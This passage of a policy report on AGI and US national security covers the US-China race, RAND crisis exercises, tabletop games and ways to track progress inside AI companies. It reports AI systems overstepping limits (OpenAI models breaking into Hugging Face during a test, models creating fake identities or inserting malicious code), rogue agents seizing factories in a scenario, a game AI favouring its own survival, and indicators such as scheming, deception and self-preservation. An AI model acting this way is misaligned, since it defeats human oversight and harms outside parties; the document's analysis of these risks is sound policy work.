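Mitre treats perceptions of AGI as potentially as important as the technology itself. Even if Fearon is right that no wonder weapon would overcome nuclear deterrence, a leader who disagrees might attack before a rival can build one.

Mueller says the race would cause a war only if it gave leaders a reason to use force and deterrence failed. The most relevant route is a preventive attack to stop or slow a rival's progress. The attacker might fire missiles at data centres, hack or sabotage chip plants and power supplies, or assassinate researchers. CNAS (2026) divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. The temptation to attack is probably strongest when one country seems to be on the cusp. But CNAS warns that the phases could blur together, because nobody may be able to tell when AGI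 has arrived.

Two contributors to RAND's collection disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the worst danger is a long period of ambiguity when neither country knows what the other has, which a quick and transparent race would shorten. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger because it makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Brundage has the better case, since Kreps's argument depends on transparency and a race gives both sides reasons for secrecy. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence even in a report meant to reassure outsiders, and the Chinese government would presumably see less than METR did.

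Chan doubts that China is racing toward AGI. The Wire China published the same argument and added that China has a strong appetite for cooperation on risks, including with the United States. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that US-China competition has held back international rules for AI. If these critics are right, faster American development is a poor remedy, and better information about China would do more good. The danger would remain, though, because one government could start a conflict in the mistaken belief that the other was racing.

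Mitre does not seem to expect war. In July 2025 he co-wrote "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't" for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

### How easing one problem can worsen another

Mitre has warned that progress on one of these problems can undermine progress on others. Suppose American officials believe that China is about a year from a cyber weapon that could disable US networks. They start a crash programme to get there first, and the following happens:

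1. China becomes less likely to get the weapon first.
2. To save time, the programme shortens its safety tests, which makes a misaligned system more likely to slip through.
3. Hurried security makes it easier for thieves to copy the model and pass it to people who want to build weapons.
4. Beijing detects the programme but cannot tell how far it has got. Chinese leaders start to consider sabotage or a preventive attack.
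5. Trust falls, and talks on keeping dangerous biological tools away from terrorists break down.

Brundage describes the pressure behind the second step, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports the last two. It argues that a race would increase tension and the risk of escalation and make cooperation less likely. It also warns that faster autonomous weapons could threaten nuclear command systems, which would make every nuclear power fear for its ability to retaliate.

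Some invented numbers show what officials would have to weigh. Assume that the outcomes below exclude one another and are equally bad:

| Outcome | Chance without the crash programme | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| China gets a decisive weapon first | 10% | 5% |
| A misaligned AI escapes control | 4% | 8% |
| Fear of the race leads to war | 3% | 6% |
| Total | 17% | 19% |

The programme halves China's chance of getting the weapon, from 10% to 5%, but adds seven percentage points of risk elsewhere, so it leaves the country worse off. It would be worthwhile only if it cut China's chance to below 3%. If that chance were only 5% to begin with, as someone who agreed with Fearon might think, no crash programme with these side effects could be worthwhile.

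Nobody knows the real numbers, and the outcomes may not be equally bad. A RAND model of the same trade-off suggests that countries will still have incentives to accelerate. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* finds that the possibility of wonder weapons makes rivalry worse. Slowing down to allow more testing makes a misaligned AI less likely, but it also gives a rival time to catch up and prolongs the ambiguity that worries Kreps.

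### Where the United States and China might cooperate

In August 2025 two other RAND researchers, Chase and Marcellino, examined where the five problems gave the United States and China reasons to fight, compete or cooperate. Their main conclusion, in RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025), is that some cooperation would probably leave both countries better able to avoid bad outcomes. They say this would take "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort", which they want to start right away.

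Mitre's testimony and the essays by Fearon, Mueller and Brundage suggest how the incentives vary from problem to problem:

| Problem | Reasons to fight or compete | Possible cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Each country fears that the other will soon be able to disarm it | Outside checks on the most capable AI |
| Shifts in power | The country that adopts AGI better gains influence | Agreements to share some technology |
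| Nonexperts with weapons | Both want the commercial and medical benefits of open research | Joint limits on access to dangerous tools |
| AI acting on its own | Each country saves time by cutting safety work | Joint research on safety and control |
| Instability | A preventive attack could slow a rival | Advance notice of major models and visits to laboratories |

Fearon thinks the leading AI powers' clearest common interest is in keeping weapons away from nonexperts. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons while they were enemies, and he thinks the leading AI powers might do the same for biological and chemical weapons. He expects this to be much harder than limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, because biological research that could produce a weapon can also produce medicines, and inspectors would struggle to tell permitted work from forbidden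 work.

The United States and China also have a stake in each other's safety research. As IAPS points out, a superintelligence that escaped American control could disempower China as well as the United States. Chinese leaders would therefore benefit if the United States learned to control AI, though they would lose if doing so gave it a decisive advantage. A better way to detect deception in a model could help both countries, and it would be easier to share than a method that also made the model more useful for military work.

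### What the list leaves out

Four of the five problems involve someone outside the US government getting or misusing power: a rival state, a nonexpert with a weapon, or the AI itself. The list omits misuse of AGI by the people in charge of it at home. Fearon cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on "AI-enabled coups", in which company leaders, heads of state or military officials use an AI workforce secretly loyal to one person. A would-be ruler normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but loyal AI systems could replace them.

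This omission matters because some remedies for the five problems would concentrate power. A single secret AGI project might improve security against Chinese spies, but it would also give fewer people control of the technology, with less outside scrutiny. Fearon thinks that if AGI conferred godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough for citizens to trust even their own government with it.

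Economic disruption is also missing, although RAND includes it in its crisis games. RAND's editors say that "stability" in the collection's papers generally refers to conflict between states, but they acknowledge that AGI could also profoundly affect economic and institutional stability. Mass unemployment could become a security problem even without a foreign enemy, for instance by causing unrest or reducing the tax revenue that pays for defence.

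Fearon would add "mass subversion", meaning influence campaigns that small groups could run with AI. He expects more distrust and division, which would make it harder for a society to deal with AGI's other effects. He doubts that AGI could make a whole population believe whatever its owner wanted.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, says in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that it is a strategic error to rely on a future "messianic" AGI instead of the uneven breakthroughs already available. Mitre's list can encourage that error because it ties each danger to AGI, even though AI could already assist hacking and give expert-level biological advice by the end of 2025.

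The list is, however, fairly broad compared with some alternatives. *Superintelligence Strategy* names three threats: rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI. Mitre and Predd cover all of these and treat instability as a separate problem, so planners have to consider whether their own policies might provoke a war.

### Using the list to judge a strategy

Mitre offered the list to the senators as a rubric for the Pentagon's next National Defense Strategy. A reader can ask what a strategy does about each problem, and whether any of its measures makes another problem worse. The second question is more useful, because writing a paragraph about each problem is much easier than making the paragraphs consistent.

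Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the government should understand the current technology, look for military uses, and prepare for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. Government experts who understood the technology would help with all five problems. Contingency plans would mostly help with surprises. Mitre wants the search for military uses to include "potential pathways to wonder weapon". Finding such a pathway first would protect the United States from a Chinese surprise, but if Beijing learned of the search, it would have more reason to fear an American first strike. A strategy that included this search would therefore need some way to reassure China, or at least to avoid alarming it.

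The rubric includes no weights for the five problems, and the weighting can decide the result. A strategist who puts wonder weapons first will favour speed and secrecy, while one who shares Fearon's priorities will put more money into biosecurity, air-gapped nuclear command systems and talks with China. Both can claim to have addressed all five problems. Before comparing their plans, officials would have to ask both strategists how likely they think a decisive weapon is and what evidence would change their minds.

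## Crisis exercises with officials in the room

Mitre's list helps officials judge a strategy on paper. RAND runs simulated emergencies, called the "Day After AGI" exercises, to find out what officials would lack in a real one. Players act as senior members of the US government and advise the president on an imagined AI crisis.

RAND used this format long before AGI became a policy subject. It ran exercises on nuclear proliferation and later, for *Strategic Information Warfare*, on a cyber crisis that coincided with a regional military conflict. The players in the cyber exercise included senior national security officials and people from telecommunications companies.

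### How an exercise works

Each two-hour exercise has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. Some groups draw on their own experience. In others, including every run of the Robot Insurgency scenario, the players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level part of the National Security Council. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Players represent their department's interests without imitating anyone who has held the job.

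Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe two turns:

1. An expert briefs the players on a crisis, using invented intelligence and public information. The players discuss what it means, consider options that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and recommend a response to the president.
2. The expert returns with news, usually bad. The players decide what to do now, and the facilitator asks them how their first decisions look in hindsight.

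Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to what the government could have done to prevent it or limit the damage.

RAND sets the scenarios 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that politics, technology and the weak points in infrastructure are otherwise much as they are today. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs. They look for key issues (the judgements that the players' decisions depended on, such as who had carried out an attack), capabilities the players wished the government had, and playbooks they wished somebody had already written and tested.

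The short format lets RAND repeat a scenario with many different groups, but it limits how deeply each group can discuss it. In a two-hour exercise with 13 players, each has an average of about nine minutes to speak, before subtracting time for briefings.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

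In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

In the first turn, the response that players preferred depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Part played by China |
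|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member of the coalition |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Necessary partner |
| Not yet known | Strengthen cyberdefences, isolate suspect data centres, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles | None |

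The first three responses conflict with one another. The United States could hardly rush forces toward Taiwan while asking Beijing for close cooperation against an AI agent. Players in all four runs therefore wanted the government to invest in quickly identifying the source of AI-enabled attacks.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the committee thinks there is a 60% chance that China is responsible and a 40% chance that a rogue AI is. Let the harm from cooperating with a guilty China be 60, and the harm from mobilising against an innocent one be 100, since the United States would then have alienated the partner it needed. The expected harm is 0.6 × 60 = 36 from cooperating and 0.4 × 100 = 40 from mobilising, so the committee should cooperate even though it thinks China is probably guilty.

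Knowing the attacker's identity for certain would spare the committee that expected harm of 36. If each day of delay adds 10 in harm, waiting is worthwhile for up to three days, but attribution takes a week in RAND's scenario. If measures that work against any attacker cut the daily harm to 5, waiting a week would add 35, slightly less than the 36 it would save. Attribution should come first only if it is fast or if the government can protect itself in the meantime.

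Some of the measures the players listed for this purpose are not no-regret measures. Stronger defences around military command networks would help against any attacker, but isolating a data centre cuts off everyone who relies on it. The players said they did not know how their emergency measures would affect the economy. In every run, some players wanted to keep developing AI during the crisis because they expected to need it for cyberdefence, and that development also needs data centres.

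The possible culprits also overlap, because a Chinese laboratory could lose control of an agent or terrorists could release one deliberately. The players asked for ways to trace an agent to its developer or owner and to tell an accident from an attack. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, recounts a smaller case from July 2026. OpenAI revealed that some of its models had found internet access during a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to complete their task. OpenAI knew the models were its own, but a government with only the damage as evidence might have needed much longer to identify their owner.

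Players in every run wanted to switch off only the most vulnerable machines, but they doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors. A shutdown would also need help from manufacturers, some of them abroad. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, though two groups worried about how this would affect security and civil rights.

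In the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the AI agents but did not know how. Ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All the groups also thought a back channel to Beijing would help, preferably one opened before the crisis. Two groups discussed whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves and could not agree. Some players thought the threat might justify it, while others feared that people would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

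The players were mostly analysts. Of the 50 people who took part, 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of those played in the last run:

| Run | Current or former officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |

The findings that came up in every run are the most useful for judging how officials might behave, because the group made up entirely of officials shared them. They include the need for attribution, doubts about a shutdown and the wish to talk to Beijing.

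### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis exercise in which no attack has occurred. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading US company says it has crossed a performance threshold that represents AGI and asks the government for direct support.

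The players had to decide how much to trust these claims. A Chinese plan to reach AGI within a year would show that Chinese leaders thought it possible, but they could be wrong. The American company wanted help, so it had a reason to exaggerate. Players stressed that the government needed its own capacity to understand frontier AI at home and abroad.

The players disagreed about what would follow even if the claims were true. Those who thought the first to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage took more seriously options that would help American developers but risk a confrontation with China. Players often proposed more capital for AI companies and looser energy regulation. They also looked for ways to give the companies sensitive or even classified data.

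Players also differed over whether they feared China or the technology more. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or slow China's, while those more concerned about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

The players' views on how much time the government had depended partly on what they meant by AGI. A model that matches people at most tasks might leave months for deliberation, while one that can quickly improve itself might leave very little. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean cutting short the government's normal procedures. That would be risky in this scenario because those procedures would also give officials time to check whether the company was telling the truth.

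Two Moonshots is more useful to planners for showing which beliefs drive the choice than for deciding what the government should do. A committee whose members shared Fearon's doubts about wonder weapons would probably have seen little reason to hurry. To understand the committee's advice, a president would need to ask what its members had believed about first-mover advantage before hearing the scenario.

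### New scenarios in 2026

In October 2025 Girven promised reports on other scenarios, including one called Cyber Surprise, and eventually a synthesis of all the findings. Two reports from 2026 cover a pandemic and a wave of cybercrime.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI had fundamentally changed biological weapons or only made existing dangers worse. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people most likely to misuse them. Restricting models could slow useful science and commerce, but focusing on likely misusers works only if the government knows who they are.

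The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is a stronger candidate for a no-regret measure than isolating data centres, because it would also help against a natural outbreak and doesn't depend on any forecast about AI.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's European branch developed them with the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Each session had 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members, so the three sessions together included far more officials than the four runs of Robot Insurgency.

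In the European scenario, criminals use a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. But the connection also gives the government some influence. It loses this advantage in the second turn, when a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints. Anyone can download and run the new model, so officials can no longer contain the problem by pressuring a single company.

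The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and they wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks and lacked a baseline assessment of how exposed their countries' infrastructure was. The American players had similar complaints, which suggests that the problems are not unique to the US government. But RAND designed both sets of exercises, and both scenarios left out information that the players then asked for.

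### Games from other organisations

RAND writes both turns of its scenarios in advance, so players give advice without seeing where it leads. The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise gives players more control over events. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by former OpenAI researcher Adler, describes a session with about a dozen people in which Adler played the AI. Others played the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one person represented everyone working on AI safety.

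Each half-hour round stood for a few months, and a whole game can last more than six hours. The AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's initial values, which produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests. Adler admits that his plans were probably worse than anything a real superintelligence would devise.

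This format can show how one player's decision changes another's options, but it assumes a fast timeline and sets the AI's values by chance. Other assumptions can also decide the outcome. In one game, a cautious and capable US government led an international pause in AI development, and the humans won easily. In another, China's government was the cautious and capable one, and the AIs won easily because Beijing had little to offer a United States that was ahead in the race and less worried about an AI takeover. This suggests one reason a Chinese-led pause might fail, though two games do not prove that it would.

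*Red Kraken* describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which members of two House committees defended the United States in a simulated 2027 cyber crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent played China. CSIS had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side had a limited number of tokens to distribute among ten targets, including ports, railways and AI-enabled logistics software. To win a target, a side needed three more tokens there than its opponent.

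The Americans spread their defences widely. The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It then turned to the commercial software and services that the military relies on to move supplies, and finally to the data behind AI logistics tools. CSIS concludes that China could gain time in a crisis by delaying American mobilisation, without doing permanent damage.

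That is plausible, but the rules made it likely. If each side had 30 tokens and the defender put three on every target, an attacker who saw this could put six on each of five targets and win all five. Game theorists call these contests Colonel Blotto games. CSIS also writes that the exercise demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. The exercise showed that the agent could exploit gaps in a defence, but it did not compare the agent's behaviour with the Chinese government's.

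The token system has one advantage over RAND's method, because it forces players to set priorities. RAND's players could ask for attribution tools, shutdown switches and backup systems without having to choose among them.

The Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted the full-day workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios* in spring 2025. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which players run states and AI companies that are racing each other. Facilitators ran these games over four years, so they had a better chance than RAND had with Robot Insurgency to notice patterns that recur across very different groups.

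### What the exercises can show

Smith and colleagues defend gaming as a way to explore a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they are related. A small group can be enough, because only one person needs to notice a gap. In one run of Robot Insurgency, players pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications that the government needed to coordinate its response. Only one group in four made this observation, which may be the most useful in the report.

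The number of groups that raise a point is a poor guide to how common a view is. If four out of four groups raise a point, the share of all such groups that would raise it could still be as low as 47%, even if the four were chosen at random. At that rate, all four would raise it about once in 20 attempts. If ten out of ten groups raise it, the share could be as low as 74%.

To choose players for Robot Insurgency, RAND started with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from agencies that AGI might affect. It also took recommendations from invitees and its own AI experts. This was a sensible way to gather informed people, but they probably took the scenario more seriously than a real cabinet would, at least at first.

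The scenarios also settle facts that would be disputed in a real crisis. Players in Two Moonshots learn from US intelligence that China has decided to pursue AGI, whereas Chan told Congress that China was not pursuing it. Players in Robot Insurgency learn after a week that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. Real officials might still be arguing about that months later, and some might suspect that China had invented the rogue AI as a cover story.

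RAND's main finding about attribution is partly a product of the exercise's design. The researchers withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn and asked players how to respond to the uncertainty, so naturally the players wanted to know who was responsible. The sharp conflict between their preferred responses is more informative, and it gives planners a reason to prepare a version of each response that does not rule out the others too early.

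None of the Robot Insurgency groups faced the same attack with better tools or a finished plan, so the exercises cannot show that the capabilities on the players' list would have led to better decisions. RAND's researchers were also looking for missing capabilities and plans from the start, which may have shaped the list.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They call their report "an initial view" and say its list of capabilities is not exhaustive. They made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs, and analysts who had watched the exercises chose the key issues from the notes. They plan to judge which policies are best only once they have enough runs of a scenario. Girven makes the larger claim that the exercises reveal how "decision quality changes as the pace of technology accelerates". To show that, RAND would need a standard for a good decision,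 but the Robot Insurgency analysis recorded what players wanted to know and have without assessing how well they chose.

The public record is also limited. The reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and the European exercises cover 23 runs, while RAND counts hundreds. Outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished runs differ from these.

Other kinds of evidence can make up for some of these weaknesses. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines observations from five RAND exercises with interviews and a review of earlier research to study how businesses and civil society could reduce the risks from AI. Officials can also check many of the gaps that players report, for example by asking the Department of Homeland Security whether it has a list of systems to disconnect first, or asking manufacturers whether they could shut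 down their robots remotely.

Smith and colleagues propose running Robot Insurgency again with players who can identify the attacker quickly, or with infrastructure that the government has already strengthened. They also want players to criticise ready-made playbooks instead of asking for new ones. If RAND assigned similar groups at random to the old and new versions, it could see whether fast attribution changes what people recommend. The government would have to test its agencies to learn whether any of them could trace an AI agent within a few days.

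## How governments could track progress inside AI companies

Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise wanted a way to check claims about progress toward AGI. Real officials would have to get the evidence from companies that keep most of it secret. Governments can spy on foreign companies, but they depend largely on what domestic companies and their staff agree to share.

### What a government would need to know

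| Question | Signs visible from outside | Evidence inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute (chips and computing time) does it have? | Buildings, cooling equipment, power supply, chip sales | Which projects use the chips |
| What is it training? | Very little | Size, method and purpose of each training run |
| What unreleased models does it have? | Published results, leaks, accidents | Test scores and internal uses |
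| How far has AI automated its research? | Faster releases, statements by staff | Internal benchmarks, staffing data, records of AI agents' work |
| Has anyone stolen its models? | Foreign hackers' activity, copies in circulation | Access logs and security investigations |

Of the five questions, the one about compute is the easiest to answer from outside a company. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public data to catalogue over 500 AI supercomputers, the largest of which have more than 100,000 chips and draw as much power as a medium-sized city. The other four questions matter more for judging whether AGI is close.

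### Proposals for indicators and warning

Intelligence analysts use a method called indicators and warning, in which they choose observable signs of an event in advance and then watch for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply it to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They propose seven indicators:

- scheming;
- manipulation of people;
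- deception;
- self-preservation;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources;
- competent pursuit of the wrong goal;
- gradual drift away from the intended behaviour.

Warning levels run from 0, when nobody has observed any of the indicators, to 5, when corrective measures no longer work. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, and level 3 covers repeated incidents in ordinary use. At level 4, such incidents are widespread, and analysts also look for deliberate concealment, measurable harm or several indicators in a single case.

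The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would be hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but the harm to an outside company looks more like level 4. Officials would need to decide how to classify such cases before tying any response to a level.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had found real examples of all seven indicators by February 2026, so new examples are not much of a warning unless they are more frequent or more serious. The indicators also track misbehaviour rather than ability, so an obedient model that automated all of a company's research might trigger none of them. To detect such a model, governments would need measures of capability like the ones discussed at the Capitol forum, or a speed-up threshold like Anthropic's.

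The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, would give intelligence agencies a larger role. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would find AI chips through supply-chain records, power use, inspections and whistleblowers. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Clusters that small would be far harder to find than a giant data centre, and finding them would require cooperation that does not exist.

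### Collecting intelligence on foreign companies

US agencies are allowed to spy on foreign AI companies for national security purposes, but a 2022 executive order forbids them to collect trade secrets just to give American companies a competitive advantage. For example, they could investigate how close the Chinese developer DeepSeek was to automating its research, but they could not steal its methods just to help OpenAI win customers.

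President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 gave the agencies mainly defensive tasks. The White House and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to review intelligence priorities so that agencies would better detect foreign threats to American AI and chip companies. The director's office also had to identify points in the AI supply chain that foreigners could disrupt. The National Security Agency had to develop classified tests of what AI models could do in cyberattacks.

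The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 replaced the memorandum as the main guide to policy and came closer to establishing a warning mission. It called for agencies to prioritise, collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. Congress has since required a Pentagon committee to assess rivals' progress.

### A worked example: Huawei's Horinger site

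Outsiders can learn a good deal about a foreign data centre without secret sources. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe the steps:

1. Satellite images showed three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone had too little cooling for powerful AI chips, so the researchers excluded it. That left four completed buildings.
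2. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated how much heat the four buildings could shed, and from that how much power their computers could use. The total was 286 megawatts.
3. They looked for signs of activity, such as water vapour above cooling towers and the coloured "ghosts" that moving fans leave in satellite images. Three buildings appeared to be running.
4. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, and assumed four months between sale and use, to work out which chips the buildings held. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.
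5. A 910C does about 76% of the work of an H100, so the site had the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s.

Horinger has roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. But the researchers' 90% interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even if their figure for Colossus 2 were exact, Horinger could have between about 3% and 12% of its capacity. Horinger is much smaller across that whole range.

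Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses images and local documents. The images showed buildings and cooling, but the researchers had to infer the chips. A government filing suggested that workers had finished the fourth building in September, and the researchers allowed three more months to install its servers. For a building still under construction, they assumed that operators would fill about 76% of the racks, the reported rate for the wider area.

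None of this shows what the chips are doing. According to Epoch AI's figures, the operating buildings can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁰ low-precision operations per second. At 40% of that peak, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in a little over four hours. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above that size. A run a thousand times larger would take about six months. Satellite images can therefore help analysts rule out some very large projects, but analysts could easily miss a smaller one among the site's ordinary work.

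One site also doesn't show how much compute a country's developers can use, because they can rent more abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, estimates that China remotely rents foreign computing power equal to about 1 million H100s in 2026, roughly 12 times Horinger's capacity, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* suggests requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, because the US government cannot otherwise know how China uses compute.

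National totals are uncertain too. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. They counted more than 1,000 facilities with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States, but these figures include ordinary data centres and so don't measure AI capacity. Chip production is another indicator. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Both methods suggest that China's domestic supply is well behind, but they don't measure how good its researchers' unreleased models are.

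### Limits on watching American companies

US intelligence agencies face different rules when they collect information about American companies. Executive Order 12333, which has governed US intelligence since 1981, treats most of these companies as "US persons". It bars agencies other than the FBI from collecting foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the companies' domestic activities. Wiretaps for foreign intelligence generally require a court to find that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The FBI can investigate suspected crimes and foreign spies, but a company's progress toward AGI is not in itself grounds for either kind of investigation.

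Agencies may accept information that a company volunteers. They can also track foreign hackers abroad, so a government might learn before a company does that somebody has stolen the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For almost everything else, officials need the company's consent, a willing insider or a law that compels disclosure.

The simplest approach is to have companies report their progress, though Trump revoked Biden's federal reporting requirement. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But companies decide how to describe their own evidence. For example, METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had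 a small sample and poorly framed questions.

Anthropic's August report gave officials another reason for caution. In the public version, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. An official who had read only the public version would not have known the estimate was so close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

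Government testing offices can examine models directly, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does for the US Commerce Department and the AI Security Institute does in Britain. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the British institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. In some of these, the models tried to create fake online identities or insert malicious code into a public software project, which satellites could not have detected. But these offices can examine only the models they receive, and the US framework for voluntary access before release does little about a model that nobody intends to release.

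Employees can reveal things their companies would rather keep private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed. Officials can learn from such warnings that insiders are frightened, but the warnings contain little that would help them measure progress. Federal trade-secret law protects employees who confidentially report a suspected crime to the government, but rapid progress toward AGI is not a crime. California's law goes further by protecting safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

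### Unreleased models and embedded evaluators

Testing offices may not have seen the most capable models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described models far more powerful than any Anthropic or OpenAI had released. They said the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

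The sources are anonymous, but other evidence supports their main claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. In August, Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it had no plans to release the model. A model used only internally could speed up research for months without triggering any check tied to a public launch.

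Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give outside evaluators more access. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. In mid-November OpenAI announced assessment agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The evaluators can publish their conclusions, but both companies can require redactions.

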